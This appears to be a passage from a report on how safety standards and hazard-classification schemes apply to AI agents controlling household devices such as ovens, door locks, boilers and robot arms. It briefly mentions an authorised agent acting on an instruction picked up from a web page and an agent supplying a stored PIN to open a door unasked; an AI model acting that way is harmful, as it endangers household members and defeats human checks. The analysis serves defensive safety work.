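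Unlike a manual, a communication protocol can enforce safety restrictions. Matter, a protocol that lets smart-home products from different companies work together, has an off-only feature for its on/off controls. A device with this feature supports the command to switch off but not the command to switch on. Matter uses the feature for cooktops, so an agent can turn off a hob that somebody forgot but can't turn one on, even if it has badly misunderstood the situation.

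Smart plugs can bypass all of these safeguards. A smart plug is a relay between the wall socket and whatever the owner plugs in, and it usually can't tell a lamp from a radiant heater. If a heater's mechanical switch was left on, a command to the plug starts the heater, and the heater's maker has no control over this.

*通信回線を利用した遠隔操作に対する要求事項* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), sets requirements for remote operation. Sockets, switches and similar wiring devices meet the requirements only if their makers restrict them to loads that pose no hazard under remote operation, or none after measures to reduce the risk. A plug for lamps could therefore pass easily, but one for any load would need something else to remove the hazard.

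METI sets further conditions for both wiring devices and appliances, unless a product's own safety standard already covers remote operation:

- The remote function is off when the product leaves the factory.
- Local operation comes first, and somebody near the appliance can easily disconnect it from the network.
- The product stays safe if the connection fails.
- It refuses conflicting commands from two or more outside places at once, if these could endanger somebody nearby.
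- It has suitable protection against mistaken operation.

The rule on conflicting commands suits a house where an agent, a phone and a timer all control the same oven. The protection against mistaken operation may work less well for agents. It is often a second screen where the user must confirm the command, which catches accidental taps. An agent that has misread the situation will probably confirm the command too, because its reasons for sending it haven't changed.

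### Appliances on public networks

Annex U, new in the 2020 edition, deals with appliances that communicate over public networks. UL Solutions says it applies when an appliance downloads software or exchanges data that affects its safety, and gives the examples of new software for a self-cleaning oven and a change to a washing machine's cycle. The annex doesn't apply if the appliance would meet the standard whatever its software did, or if the connection carries only monitoring messages.

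Its most important requirements for an agent are that developers keep the software that handles the network separate from the rest, and that the appliance's safe operation not depend on remote communication. So if the broadband fails while an oven is on, the oven must still control its temperature, and a crash in the network software must not disable the overheating protection.

IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025), the first amendment to the 2020 edition, defines this separation more precisely. It defines partitioning as dividing software into modules with different functions and defined interfaces between them. Separated functions can exchange data only through these interfaces. A manufacturer can separate functions by using two microprocessors, or one that gives each function its own routines and memory and checks for errors. The amendment also defines safety-related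 software as software that implements safety functions.

With good separation, an agent can request 200°C but can't change the temperature at which the cut-out acts, provided the interface accepts no command that adjusts the cut-out. If the manufacturer includes such a command, the appliance loses this protection even though the separation is intact.

Annex U also requires access control. The appliance must use cryptography to identify the sender, verify its identity and check that it has permission. UL Solutions adds that the annex doesn't list acceptable cryptographic techniques. These measures block unauthorised senders, but they don't stop an authorised agent from acting on an instruction it picked up from a web page, because the appliance still receives an authenticated message from a permitted sender.

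Home platforms add their own checks for the most sensitive devices. Voice assistants have long required a PIN to unlock a front door, and people usually need a code to disarm a burglar alarm. A PIN works because someone who knows it has to give it at that moment. If the owner stores it where the agent can read it, the agent can supply it without being asked, and the PIN no longer shows that a person wants the door open. Home Assistant leaves much of the choice to the owner, who decides which devices to expose.

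Meanwhile, platforms compete on convenience. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google has finished speeding up common smart-home commands for its Gemini assistant. *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that users can also combine music and other commands in a single request. Both changes are harmless for lamps, but for a lock, the platform would have to check each command in a combined request. Otherwise, a request for a song could also unlock the door.

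Annex U's protections will take years to reach many kitchens. IEC recommended that countries adopt the 2020 edition between 12 and 36 months after publication, but manufacturers can use it only with a part 2 written for that edition. UL Solutions warns that some manufacturers may still have to follow older versions. An oven bought in 2019 won't have these protections unless its maker went beyond the standard of the time.

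### An agent acting at 3 a.m.

Suppose the boiler locks out on a winter night. At 3 a.m. a kitchen sensor reads 4°C, and the agent turns on the oven to warm the room without being asked. The IEC wrote its 2006 rules long before language models could run a house, and the rules make most sense if a person sends the command. It is therefore unclear whether the agent's action is remote operation, automatic control or neither.

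The wording favours treating an agent's command as remote operation. IEC's definition concerns the command and its route, and it doesn't mention a person. The agent's command travels over a network from a computer that may be hundreds of miles away. METI's definition also refers only to a command from out of sight, and the access controls in Annex U cover "users and/or devices". This reading also suits the purpose of the rules, since somebody who walks into the kitchen needs the same protection from an unexpectedly hot oven, whoever turned it on. The main objection is that "out of sight" is an odd test for software, because an agent with a camera in the kitchen might have a better view of the oven than its owner does. The test makes more sense for an owner on a bus, who would see the tray if they were at home.

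Classing the agent as an automatic control would not exempt the oven from the rules on remote operation. The exemption is for appliances that can operate automatically without causing a hazard, and an automatic controller doesn't make an oven one of them. The argument for classing the agent this way is that, like a thermostat, it turned on the heat when the temperature fell. IEC 60730-1 covers controls that respond to temperature, humidity, light or the passage of time, including networked ones. On this reading, the agent is a class A control and needs no more permission at 3 a.m. than a heating timer does. But the standard also covers a control's operating values, times and sequences where the equipment's safety depends on them, and an agent has no fixed temperature at which it will decide to use the oven as a heater.

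Perhaps it is neither. The introduction to the 2020 edition discusses appliances "designed on new principles", and advises countries that apply the standard to them to consider what counts as normal operation, who the likely users are, and whether the appliance runs attended or unattended. The last consideration fits the agent well. IEC has separate sequences of fire-resistance tests for attended and unattended appliances. When the owner preheats the oven from the bus, at least one person knows that it is on, but when an agent turns it on at 3 a.m., nobody does. The drawback of this reading is that it leaves the agent without specific rules until a committee writes some.

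Remote operation is the best reading of an agent's command for now. The oven may be unable to distinguish the agent's message from its owner's, so its protections have to work for both. The choice between the first two readings makes little difference for a hob whose manual prohibits both timers and remote-control systems.

The rules don't specify what an owner agrees to by turning on the oven's remote setting. An owner who leaves it on to preheat the oven on the way home has agreed to their own commands, and has probably never considered that an agent might use the oven to heat the kitchen. A setting that turned itself off after each run would solve most of this problem, because someone would have to go to the oven before every use and could notice a tray left inside. But an owner who forgot to turn the setting on in the morning would come home to a cold oven.

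## How do existing schemes weigh the authority given to software?

Appliance standards mostly ignore how much a controller can do on its own. They treat a heating timer and an agent the same if both send the same command to an oven. Several other schemes consider control authority, meaning how directly software can cause a physical effect without a person or another system intervening.

### The US military standard

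The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) covers military equipment from design to disposal. For hardware, it combines severity with probability, much as IEC 61508 does. For software, it replaces probability with control authority, because engineers can't use historical data to estimate how often a particular software function will fail. This avoids IEC 61508's trouble with numerical targets for software.

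The standard has four severity categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria, which include environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
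| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Less than $100,000 |

There are five software control categories.

| Category | What the software can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can reliably intervene before the accident |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene; or displays information that someone must act on immediately |
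| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a separate "control entity" must complete, with several independent protections against each hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | Gives safety information to an operator, who doesn't need to act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor gives safety information |

Category 3 also includes software that informs critical decisions, if several independent protections back it up. The two scales together give a software criticality index.

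| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work that developers must do on the software. Index 5 requires none, and index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires in-depth safety testing and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of its design, and index 1 also adds an analysis of its code. The Department of Defense stresses that the matrix is not an assessment of risk, although it looks like one.

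### A door lock, and advice about a door

If an agent unlocks the front door at night, a small child could wander into the road and die, so the severity is catastrophic. If the bolt moves immediately on command, the agent is in category 1 and the index is 1. The family could add an alarm that sounds for ten seconds before the bolt moves and lets anybody cancel the command. That would put the agent in category 2, but the index would still be 1. To get the less serious index of 2, the family might need to require a parent to press a button beside the door to complete the command, and add further protection such as a latch out of the child's reach.

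A burglary is harder to classify under the military standard, because the standard defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm, and a burglar acts on purpose. Like the IEC's rules on remote operation, the standard is of little help with intruders.

An agent that only gives advice usually gets a lower grade. If it tells the owner that the visitor is probably the plumber, the owner can ignore it and nobody gets hurt, so the agent is in category 4 and the index is 3 even if a mistake could be fatal. But if the household relies on the agent to read a carbon monoxide sensor and warn people to leave, somebody must act on the warning immediately. That puts the agent in category 2 with an index of 1, the same grade as the agent that moves the bolt, although it controls no actuator.

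The other devices also get plausible grades:

- **Lamp:** In a living room, the worst likely injury is negligible, so the index is 4 even if the agent has full control.
- **Robot arm:** A crushed hand is a critical injury. The index is 1 if nothing can stop the arm in time, and 2 if an independent stop function can.
- **Boiler:** A scald can kill, but the agent only requests heat, and the thermostat and the cut-out both stand between that request and boiling water. This fits category 3, which gives an index of 2, provided a thermostat counts as a "control entity". The standard doesn't define the term.
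- **Oven:** A fire can also kill, and nothing in the oven detects a plastic tray. The agent is in category 1 and the index is 1.

The scheme therefore sets stricter requirements for an agent that controls the oven than for one that requests heat from the boiler. A scheme based on severity alone would not make this distinction.

### Can anyone do the work that index 1 requires?

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) tried to apply the standard to machine learning for the US Navy in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They concluded that developers probably couldn't complete the work required for index 1. Analysing code typically includes checking that tests exercise each condition behind each decision in the program. A trained neural network doesn't contain its decisions as separate conditions, and testing every possible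 input would take far too long even for small systems.

They advise reducing the severity of the hazard or the authority of the software. For catastrophic hazards they recommend category 3, the least authority software can have if it controls hazardous hardware or provides safety-critical information. They note that this is harder to achieve with AI, because in many applications the AI is the only system that analyzes the data and decides what to do.

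Category 3 only partly solves the problem, because a catastrophic hazard in that category has an index of 2, which still requires an analysis of the design. Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what such an analysis would mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. Someone who rents a language model over the internet can be confident of completing only the testing that index 4 requires. Under the matrix, testing alone is enough if the harm is negligible, if it is marginal and the agent is in category 3, or if it is no worse than critical and the agent only has influence.

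The standard can still allow software that falls short. If the work for index 1 is incomplete, the developers record a high risk, and the program manager either pays for the work or seeks formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. This process works in an organisation with safety staff. In a home, the owner would have to act as both program manager and user representative, and would know less about the model than either.

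The parent's button also gives less protection than it seems to. The Department of the Air Force's (2026) supplement for its Arnold test complex puts the probability of human error in safety-critical applications between 0.001 and 0.1. Analysts there who rely on a person as a major protection can't claim a mishap probability lower than level C, which the main standard defines as "occasional", meaning the mishap is likely to happen at some point in the item's life.

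The 2012 matrix still seems to be in force. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the 2012 edition, E, with one change. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, link that change to a plan for reducing harm to civilians. They report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that an edition F would follow only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved. The Air Force supplement, dated 1 May 2026, still uses edition E.

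### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international report on AI and functional safety, instead considers how close the AI is to a safety function and how well engineers can verify the AI. It has no separate axis for severity, which engineers consider earlier, when they decide which safety functions the equipment needs and how dependable those functions must be.

The text from the Bureau of Indian Standards gives six usage levels.

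| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions | A neural network that looks for a flame and shuts the gas valve |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but can't make its decisions | AI that checks the flame sensor for wear |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety-related system whose resulting function can make decisions automatically | AI that writes the program for a cut-out |
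| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | AI that searches a cut-out's test records |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI that changes how often a cut-out has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | AI confined by "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" |

The second axis has three technology classes. AI is in class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards, as they could with a simple formula with hand-chosen parameters. It is in class II if those standards aren't enough but engineers can identify additional methods that cover what the standards don't. It is in class III if engineers can't identify such methods.

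To use the scheme, an engineer finds the usage level and the class, then looks up the combination.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply existing standards | Apply their concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the AI must finish learning before it goes into use. At level D, it may continue to learn because nothing it learns can affect the safety function. The report offers the table as an example classification, not as a set of requirements.

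### Where does a language-model agent fall?

An agent that runs the heating is at level C or D, because it is not part of the boiler's cut-out and was not used to develop it. It is at level C if its mistakes send the water towards overheating and the cut-out has to act more often. The report gives this as an example of an indirect effect.

Level D requires both segregation and behaviour control. Segregation stops the agent from changing the cut-out but not from repeatedly overheating the water, which behaviour control has to prevent. An ordinary thermostat can do much of this, but an agent that switches the heating on and off every minute could wear out the thermostat's contacts early and so increase the demands on the cut-out. A minimum time between switches would deal with this.

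The class is harder to settle. The case for class III is that a language model's parameters are too complex for anyone to understand or verify individually. The report calls this a major challenge for neural networks in general, but places deep learning models in "Class II or Class III". A household agent poses further problems because requests are unlimited and the supplier may replace the model.

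The case for class II is that engineers choose the required properties separately for each application, so they might be able to show everything a very narrow application needs. Suppose a manufacturer freezes one version of a model and lets it choose only among five room temperatures between 16°C and 21°C. Engineers could test it on thousands of realistic requests, check every command against the list, and measure how often it chooses poorly. This argument is reasonable, but most of the confidence comes from the list and very little from the model. Once such a list keeps the agent from affecting the safety function, the agent qualifies for level D and its class no longer matters.

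A general household agent, with many tools and a model that may change, is best treated as class III for now, which limits it to level D in the table. A frozen model with a narrow job might qualify as class II, and so for level C, but someone would first have to specify the additional methods and show that they work.

The table can also miss hazards that no safety function covers. Levels C and D concern the AI's effect on a safety function, and an ordinary oven has none that responds to a plastic tray. An agent that controls the oven could therefore reach level D for that hazard because it has no safety function to affect. Engineers are still supposed to apply existing standards at level D, and a proper hazard analysis would show the risk of fire and might lead to a new safety function. But anyone who read only the usage level would think the oven was safe.

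These judgements may change, because the report says only that no adequate methods for class III were known when it came out in January 2024. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for AI within safety functions and for non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI. Engineers will use Part 1 alongside existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 2* will give guidance, and *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

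### Responsibility levels for heating and ventilation

More recent schemes deal with language models directly. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They sorted the studies into four levels of responsibility:

1. The model gives advice, and a person decides and acts.
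2. The model produces something, such as code or a set of parameters, and a person reviews it before use.
3. The model issues commands without prior approval, but the stakes are low, as with room temperatures chosen for comfort.
4. The model issues commands that directly affect safety, such as an emergency boiler shutdown, and no person oversees them.

Four studies were at the third level and none at the fourth. Neubauer and colleagues attribute this to restraint among researchers, and it suggests that the people who know these systems best don't yet trust a model with safety-critical equipment. It is weaker evidence about homes, because the review left out preprints and vendor demonstrations, and homeowners who connect an agent to a boiler relay don't usually publish the results. Only four of the 66 studies had reached a pilot in a real building.

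The levels can also be hard to apply. In one pilot, a model set temperatures in a real office for about seven and a half weeks and cut energy use by 47.9%. The reviewers describe this as closed-loop control, but it isn't among the four studies they list as autonomous. A single reviewer coded all the studies, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed.

A more basic problem is that the scale mixes authority with severity. The first two levels depend on what a person does with the model's output, while the third and fourth differ in severity. An agent that advises an engineer to keep running an overheating boiler is at the first level, although the advice could kill somebody. The military matrix handles this better because it rates severity and authority separately.

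The scale distinguishes between two uses of the same equipment. An agent that sets a boiler's target room temperature to 20°C is at the third level, and one that people rely on to shut the boiler down in an emergency is at the fourth.

### Does a single top tier help?

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes a scheme for organisations that build their own agents. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius" (how widely a failure could cause harm). The agent goes into Tier 3, the highest, if it scores 3 on any dimension or works with full autonomy. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on all twelve.

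Liu and colleagues give a typical profile for each kind of agent. Their physical agent, a category that covers autonomous vehicles, surgical robots and industrial machinery, scores 3 for autonomy, authority to act, blast radius and reversibility, and falls in Tier 3. No rule puts every physical agent in that tier, but most household agents would probably be there too. An agent that controls devices from several makers scores 3 for access to third-party systems, and long-term memory also scores 3. An agent that only switches lamps but remembers for months when the family goes to bed would therefore be in the same tier as one that controls a gas boiler.

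Agents that only give advice can also fall into the top tier. The typical decision-support agent averages only 1.42 and leaves every final decision to a person, but it goes into Tier 3 because it may handle regulated data such as medical records. That is a sensible warning about privacy, but it doesn't help anyone decide which actuators an agent may command.

The designers expect the objection that the scheme is too strict. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build in protections. This is a good argument against averaging, since a low score for data sensitivity doesn't make a boiler less dangerous, but it doesn't justify stopping at three tiers. Under the military standard, a low score can't cancel out a possible death either, yet the standard still distinguishes a door that opens at once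 from one that needs a parent to press a button.

Scoring is also subjective, as the designers acknowledge, and it can change an agent's tier. The scoring guide gives "full transaction execution authority" a 3. But the designers' own example of a typical transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, scores 1 for authority to act, the score meant for agents that only read or advise. This puts the agent in Tier 2, when a score of 3 would have put it in Tier 3.

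A coarse tier is still useful for triage. A company with two hundred agents has to decide which ones its safety staff should look at first, and "anything that moves machinery" is a reasonable place to start. The measures suggested for Tier 3, such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval, suit that purpose. They are much less useful for deciding whether an agent may control a lamp or an oven, where the separate scores for reversibility and blast radius are more informative.

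The tiers also take little account of physical protection. None of the twelve dimensions covers whether there is an independent cut-out between the agent and the hazard, though an assessor might allow for one when assessing blast radius. If an engineer fitted the boiler with a second cut-out, the agent would still be in Tier 3 because of its long-term memory.

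## What should be classified: the device, the command or the situation?

A single hazard tier for the whole agent can't distinguish a lamp from a boiler. The simplest alternative is to classify each device, rating lamps low hazard and ovens high. An owner can do this in an afternoon, and Home Assistant already works this way when it lets owners choose which devices to expose to voice assistants. But a device's class applies to every command the device accepts, so an agent that isn't allowed to control the oven can't turn it off when somebody has left it on.

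Classifying each command solves that problem. Matter's off-only feature does this for cooktops, and *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) does it more fully for agents that manage wireless networks. It describes a catalogue of ten command types, each with a fixed reversibility and risk class that are set before any software judges the circumstances. Engineers can review such a list in advance, and nothing an agent reads on a web page can change it.

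A command's name isn't enough to classify it, though. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades calls to office tools by how reversible they are and how far their effects reach, so two calls to the same tool can fall in different tiers. A narrow search, for example, may rank below a bulk export. In the home, HassTurnOn can turn on a lamp or a fan heater, so its class has to depend on the device and the settings too.

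Even a command as specific as "oven on at 200°C" is routine when the oven is empty but dangerous when there is a towel inside. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines each household hazard by the action, the objects involved and their properties. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is safe only when the burner is cold. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scented candle, which is fine on the coffee table but a fire hazard on a windowsill beside the curtains.

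The drawback of classifying situations is that someone or something has to identify them. An ordinary oven can't detect a towel. A camera might, but checking it takes time. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home where hazards keep developing while an agent investigates, four tasks start with the same smoke alarm but have causes that need different responses. *HomeLoop* also cites an earlier experiment with fires, floods and wind. GPT-4 was the strongest agent when the simulation paused for it to think, but when the hazards kept spreading as it thought, it did worse on average than a simple rule-based policy.

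### Fourteen commands

The table grades commands to the five devices on a simple scale made up for illustration. A command is low hazard if it could not credibly cause death or lasting injury. It is medium if it could, but people can usually avoid the harm or someone can usually undo the command in time. It is high if it could and neither of these is usually possible.

| Command and situation | Worst credible harm | Who is exposed | Could they avoid it? | Can somebody undo it? | Class |
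|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lamp:** on, in a bedroom at night | Lost sleep | The sleeper | Yes | Yes | Low |
| **Lamp:** off, with somebody on the stairs | Fatal fall | That person | Hardly | Not in time | High |
| **Door lock:** lock, with a handle that always opens it from inside | Somebody shut out for a while | A latecomer | Yes | Yes | Low |
| **Door lock:** unlock, with the household asleep | Attack by an intruder, or a child in the road | The household | Hardly | Not once somebody has gone through | High |
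| **Door lock:** lock, during a fire, with no manual release | Death | Everybody inside | No | Perhaps not in time | High |
| **Oven:** off | Spoiled meal | Nobody | Not needed | Yes | Low |
| **Oven:** on, empty, with the cook beside it | Minor burn | The cook | Yes | Yes | Low |
| **Oven:** on, with a towel inside and the household asleep | Fatal fire | The household and neighbours | Hardly | Not once the towel is burning | High |
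| **Gas boiler:** request heat, with healthy adults at home | Stuffy room | The household | Yes | Yes | Low |
| **Gas boiler:** heating off, in a freeze, with a frail person at home | Fatal hypothermia | That person | Perhaps not | Usually, for some hours | Medium |
| **Gas boiler:** reset after an overheating lockout | Severe scald | Anybody near the pipes or tank | Hardly | Not in time | High |
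| **Robot arm:** stop, with an empty gripper | Ruined experiment | Nobody | Not needed | Yes | Low |
| **Robot arm:** move slowly, with a hand in the working area | Crushed fingers | The technician | Usually | No | Medium |
| **Robot arm:** open the gripper, with a flask of acid in it | Blindness | The technician | Hardly | No | High |

The grades are based on the assumption that each device's own protections work. The boiler's reset is an exception because it cancels the lockout meant to make someone look for the fault.

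Every device has at least one low-hazard command and one high-hazard command. Grading devices by their most hazardous command would put the lamp and the boiler in the same class, which isn't useful. Grading each command separately works much better, especially for the oven, since "off" is safe in almost any kitchen.

An agent should not have general permission to turn things off. Turning off an oven is safe, but turning off the light on the stairs or the heating in a freeze can be dangerous. Locking a door can also trap people inside, unless the lock has an inside handle that works whatever the agent does. Such a handle protects people better than classifying the command more carefully.

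If the towel catches fire while everybody is out, no one in the house gets burned, but nobody is there to smell the smoke and turn the oven off. The fire would probably destroy property in a detached house, but in a block of flats it could kill the neighbours.

This scale ignores likelihood, so a lamp can get the same grade as a burning towel even though people spend only a minute or two a day on the stairs. Under the car industry's grades, a fatal fall with very low exposure and little chance of avoidance would be ASIL A, the lowest level, and a fall that people would probably survive would only be QM. But adding likelihood would require estimating how often an agent turns off the wrong lamp at the wrong moment, and few owners could do that.

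A sensible compromise is to give each command a default class based on its worst credible situation, and lower it only when something other than the agent confirms that the situation is safer. "Oven on" would start in the high-hazard class and could move to a lower one once somebody had looked inside the oven and pressed a switch.

### Where lists of hazards run out

Giving every command a fixed class requires somebody to think of the worst credible situation in advance. This is feasible for a heating timer, which does only a few things. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, argue that the usual method of listing a machine's functions and then each function's hazards fails for robots that accept open-ended instructions. No one can write down every request. The number of situations also grows quickly. Farag and colleagues' method generated 732,370 pairs of actions and situations from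 only 41 causes of hazards and 181 simulated household scenes.

Harmless commands can also combine into a harmful sequence. Suppose an agent starts the oven for dinner. Ten minutes later the family goes out, and the agent follows its standing instruction to turn off the lights and lock the door when the last person leaves. Each command is reasonable, but together they leave a hot oven in a dark, locked house.

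*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in an office. A hypothetical agent can list calendar events, change them and send emails. When a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues about the appointment. None of the three tools is dangerous by itself, so classifying each tool separately would have missed this leak of private information. Doshi and colleagues argue that narrow agents are easier to secure than general ones because engineers can state precisely what a narrow agent must not do.

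### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that come from unsafe commands and interactions, including those where no part has failed. This suits agents, since an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out four steps in the *STPA Handbook*:

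1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which hazards could lead to them. For the boiler, the losses include a scald, a death from cold and a flooded house.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what information comes back. Here the agent commands a relay, the relay signals the boiler, and a room sensor reports the temperature.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. These are commands, or missing commands, that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard".
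4. Work out why each one might happen.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it shouldn't, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The following table applies these four categories to two commands an agent might send to a boiler.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Too long or too short |
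|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request heat | The pipes are close to freezing | A plumber has disconnected a radiator | The pipes have already frozen | The agent stops before the hot-water tank is hot enough to kill bacteria |
| Reset the burner | The boiler has locked out in a freeze after a harmless fault | The fault that overheated the water is still there | The water hasn't cooled yet | Doesn't apply, since a reset has no duration |

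Each entry must state the context in which the command is unsafe. Leveson and Thomas note that if a command were always unsafe, engineers would never have included it in the design. They also insist that the context describe the true state of the equipment, whatever the controller believes. For example, "The agent resets the burner while the fault remains" is a proper entry, but the agent's belief that the fault has gone is a cause and belongs in the fourth step.

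Engineers then negate each entry to get a rule. The agent must not reset the burner while the fault remains, and it must not leave the boiler off in a freeze if the fault was harmless. To obey both rules, the agent would have to know which kind of fault it was, and it can't learn that from a room sensor. It is safer to withhold the reset command and have the agent wake somebody up. Classifying the reset as "high" would have led to caution, but it wouldn't have shown that the agent lacks the information to use the command safely.

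The fourth step reveals further problems. The sensor might be in a warm cupboard and report 15°C while the pipes in the loft freeze. Or the agent might assume that an earlier request for heat worked, although the boiler has locked out and the agent receives no feedback about it. The *STPA Handbook* lists that kind of assumption as a common flaw.

Leveson and Thomas say the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. An analysis can still be incomplete, because the analyst has to think of the contexts and may miss one, such as a towel in an oven. Analysts using STPA also consider only the worst case and keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists. STPA therefore shows what must not happen but not how dependable the protection needs to be, so engineers still need a risk graph or a similar method.

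### Generating hazards from attributes

Chen and colleagues aim to identify hazards that might otherwise be overlooked. Their system, ARGOS, published in February 2026, starts from an instruction and generates possible hazards from the attributes of the people, objects and tasks in it. In one example, a household robot has to deliver hot soup while a child is playing.

1. Software picks out the important terms, such as "child" and "delivery".
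2. It looks up each term in a rule base written by experts. A child is 80 to 120 cm tall and can accelerate sideways at more than 2 m/s² within 0.3 seconds. A delivery requires a steady grip and a precise release.
3. A language model combines up to three of these factors and describes an accident that needs all of them. If removing one factor would still leave an accident, the scenario doesn't qualify.
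4. The model then writes a safety requirement, using the robot's specifications and relevant standards.

In the soup example, the model identified a scenario in which the child runs in front of the robot and the emergency stop, usually the safe action, injures the child by spilling hot soup on them. The resulting requirement limits how sharply the robot may brake while it carries something hot.

ARGOS expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazards. Three human reviewers gave each of 108 sampled scenarios a score out of ten, without knowing which method had produced it. ARGOS averaged 7.26 for finding rare or hidden risks, compared with 6.43 for the same kind of model without the attributes and 5.29 for a model told to reason step by step. The step-by-step version often repeated itself. For example, in a scenario about carrying hot water, it described slipping six times in different words.

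The same approach could identify the towel fire. A rule base might describe a towel as flammable and an oven as hot enough to ignite it, and ARGOS already has an attribute for a home where nobody is present to watch or intervene. Combining these three facts would reveal the hazard. Experts would still have to list the attributes of common objects, including towels, but that is much easier than listing every accident those objects could cause. The scores also measure how good the hazards look to reviewers, not what share of real hazards the system finds. Chen and colleagues present it as an assistant to experts, which seems right.

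### Who may assign the class?

An oven's manufacturer knows what the oven can do but not what is inside it at a given time. The owner can check the contents but probably can't judge how reliable a cut-out is. A tool's developer may also label it, but Doshi and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol makes these labels optional and advises treating tools as untrusted. They suggest that in an open market, somebody would have to certify the labels.

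The agent could assign the class itself, since it may have the most recent information about the kitchen. The best evidence on how well language models do this comes from research on cars. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard assessments from industrial projects, all concerning a car that accelerates or delivers torque when it shouldn't. Certified engineers had rated the severity, exposure and controllability of each case. Nine models then rated a test set of 1,000 cases, with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning first, which gave 18 set-ups.

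Wu and colleagues report macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and average a model's scores on each class, counting rare classes as much as common ones. A model scores well on a class if it finds most of the cases that belong there and wrongly includes few others. Wu and colleagues also wrote a program with a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

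| Judgement | Best model | Simple rules | Set-ups that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| Final class (ASIL) | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

Models did worst on controllability, which for an oven means whether somebody could reach it in time. In one case, a person was crossing the road 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers rated this simply controllable and assigned ASIL B, but the model rated it difficult to control and assigned ASIL D.

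That mistake was at least cautious, but the models also underestimated hazards. When the right answer was ASIL A, B or C, they wrongly chose QM, meaning no special safety requirements, in 14.9% of cases. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 41.0%. An owner who tells an agent to think carefully about the risk could therefore make it less safe.

These scores are limited evidence, because *SAFARI* covers one malfunction in one industry and later models may do better. Human assessors also disagree, as Malm and colleagues found with their robot cell, though the two engineers who reviewed each *SAFARI* case agreed about 90% of the time. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* reports more encouraging results, with 70–90% accuracy when a model scored severity, occurrence and detectability from several diagrams of car systems.

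Models also seem better at ranking harms than at assigning formal classes. Farag and colleagues had two models score the severity of household hazards, and most of the three human judges agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 pairs. The comparisons were fairly easy because the two hazards in each pair always came from different severity levels.

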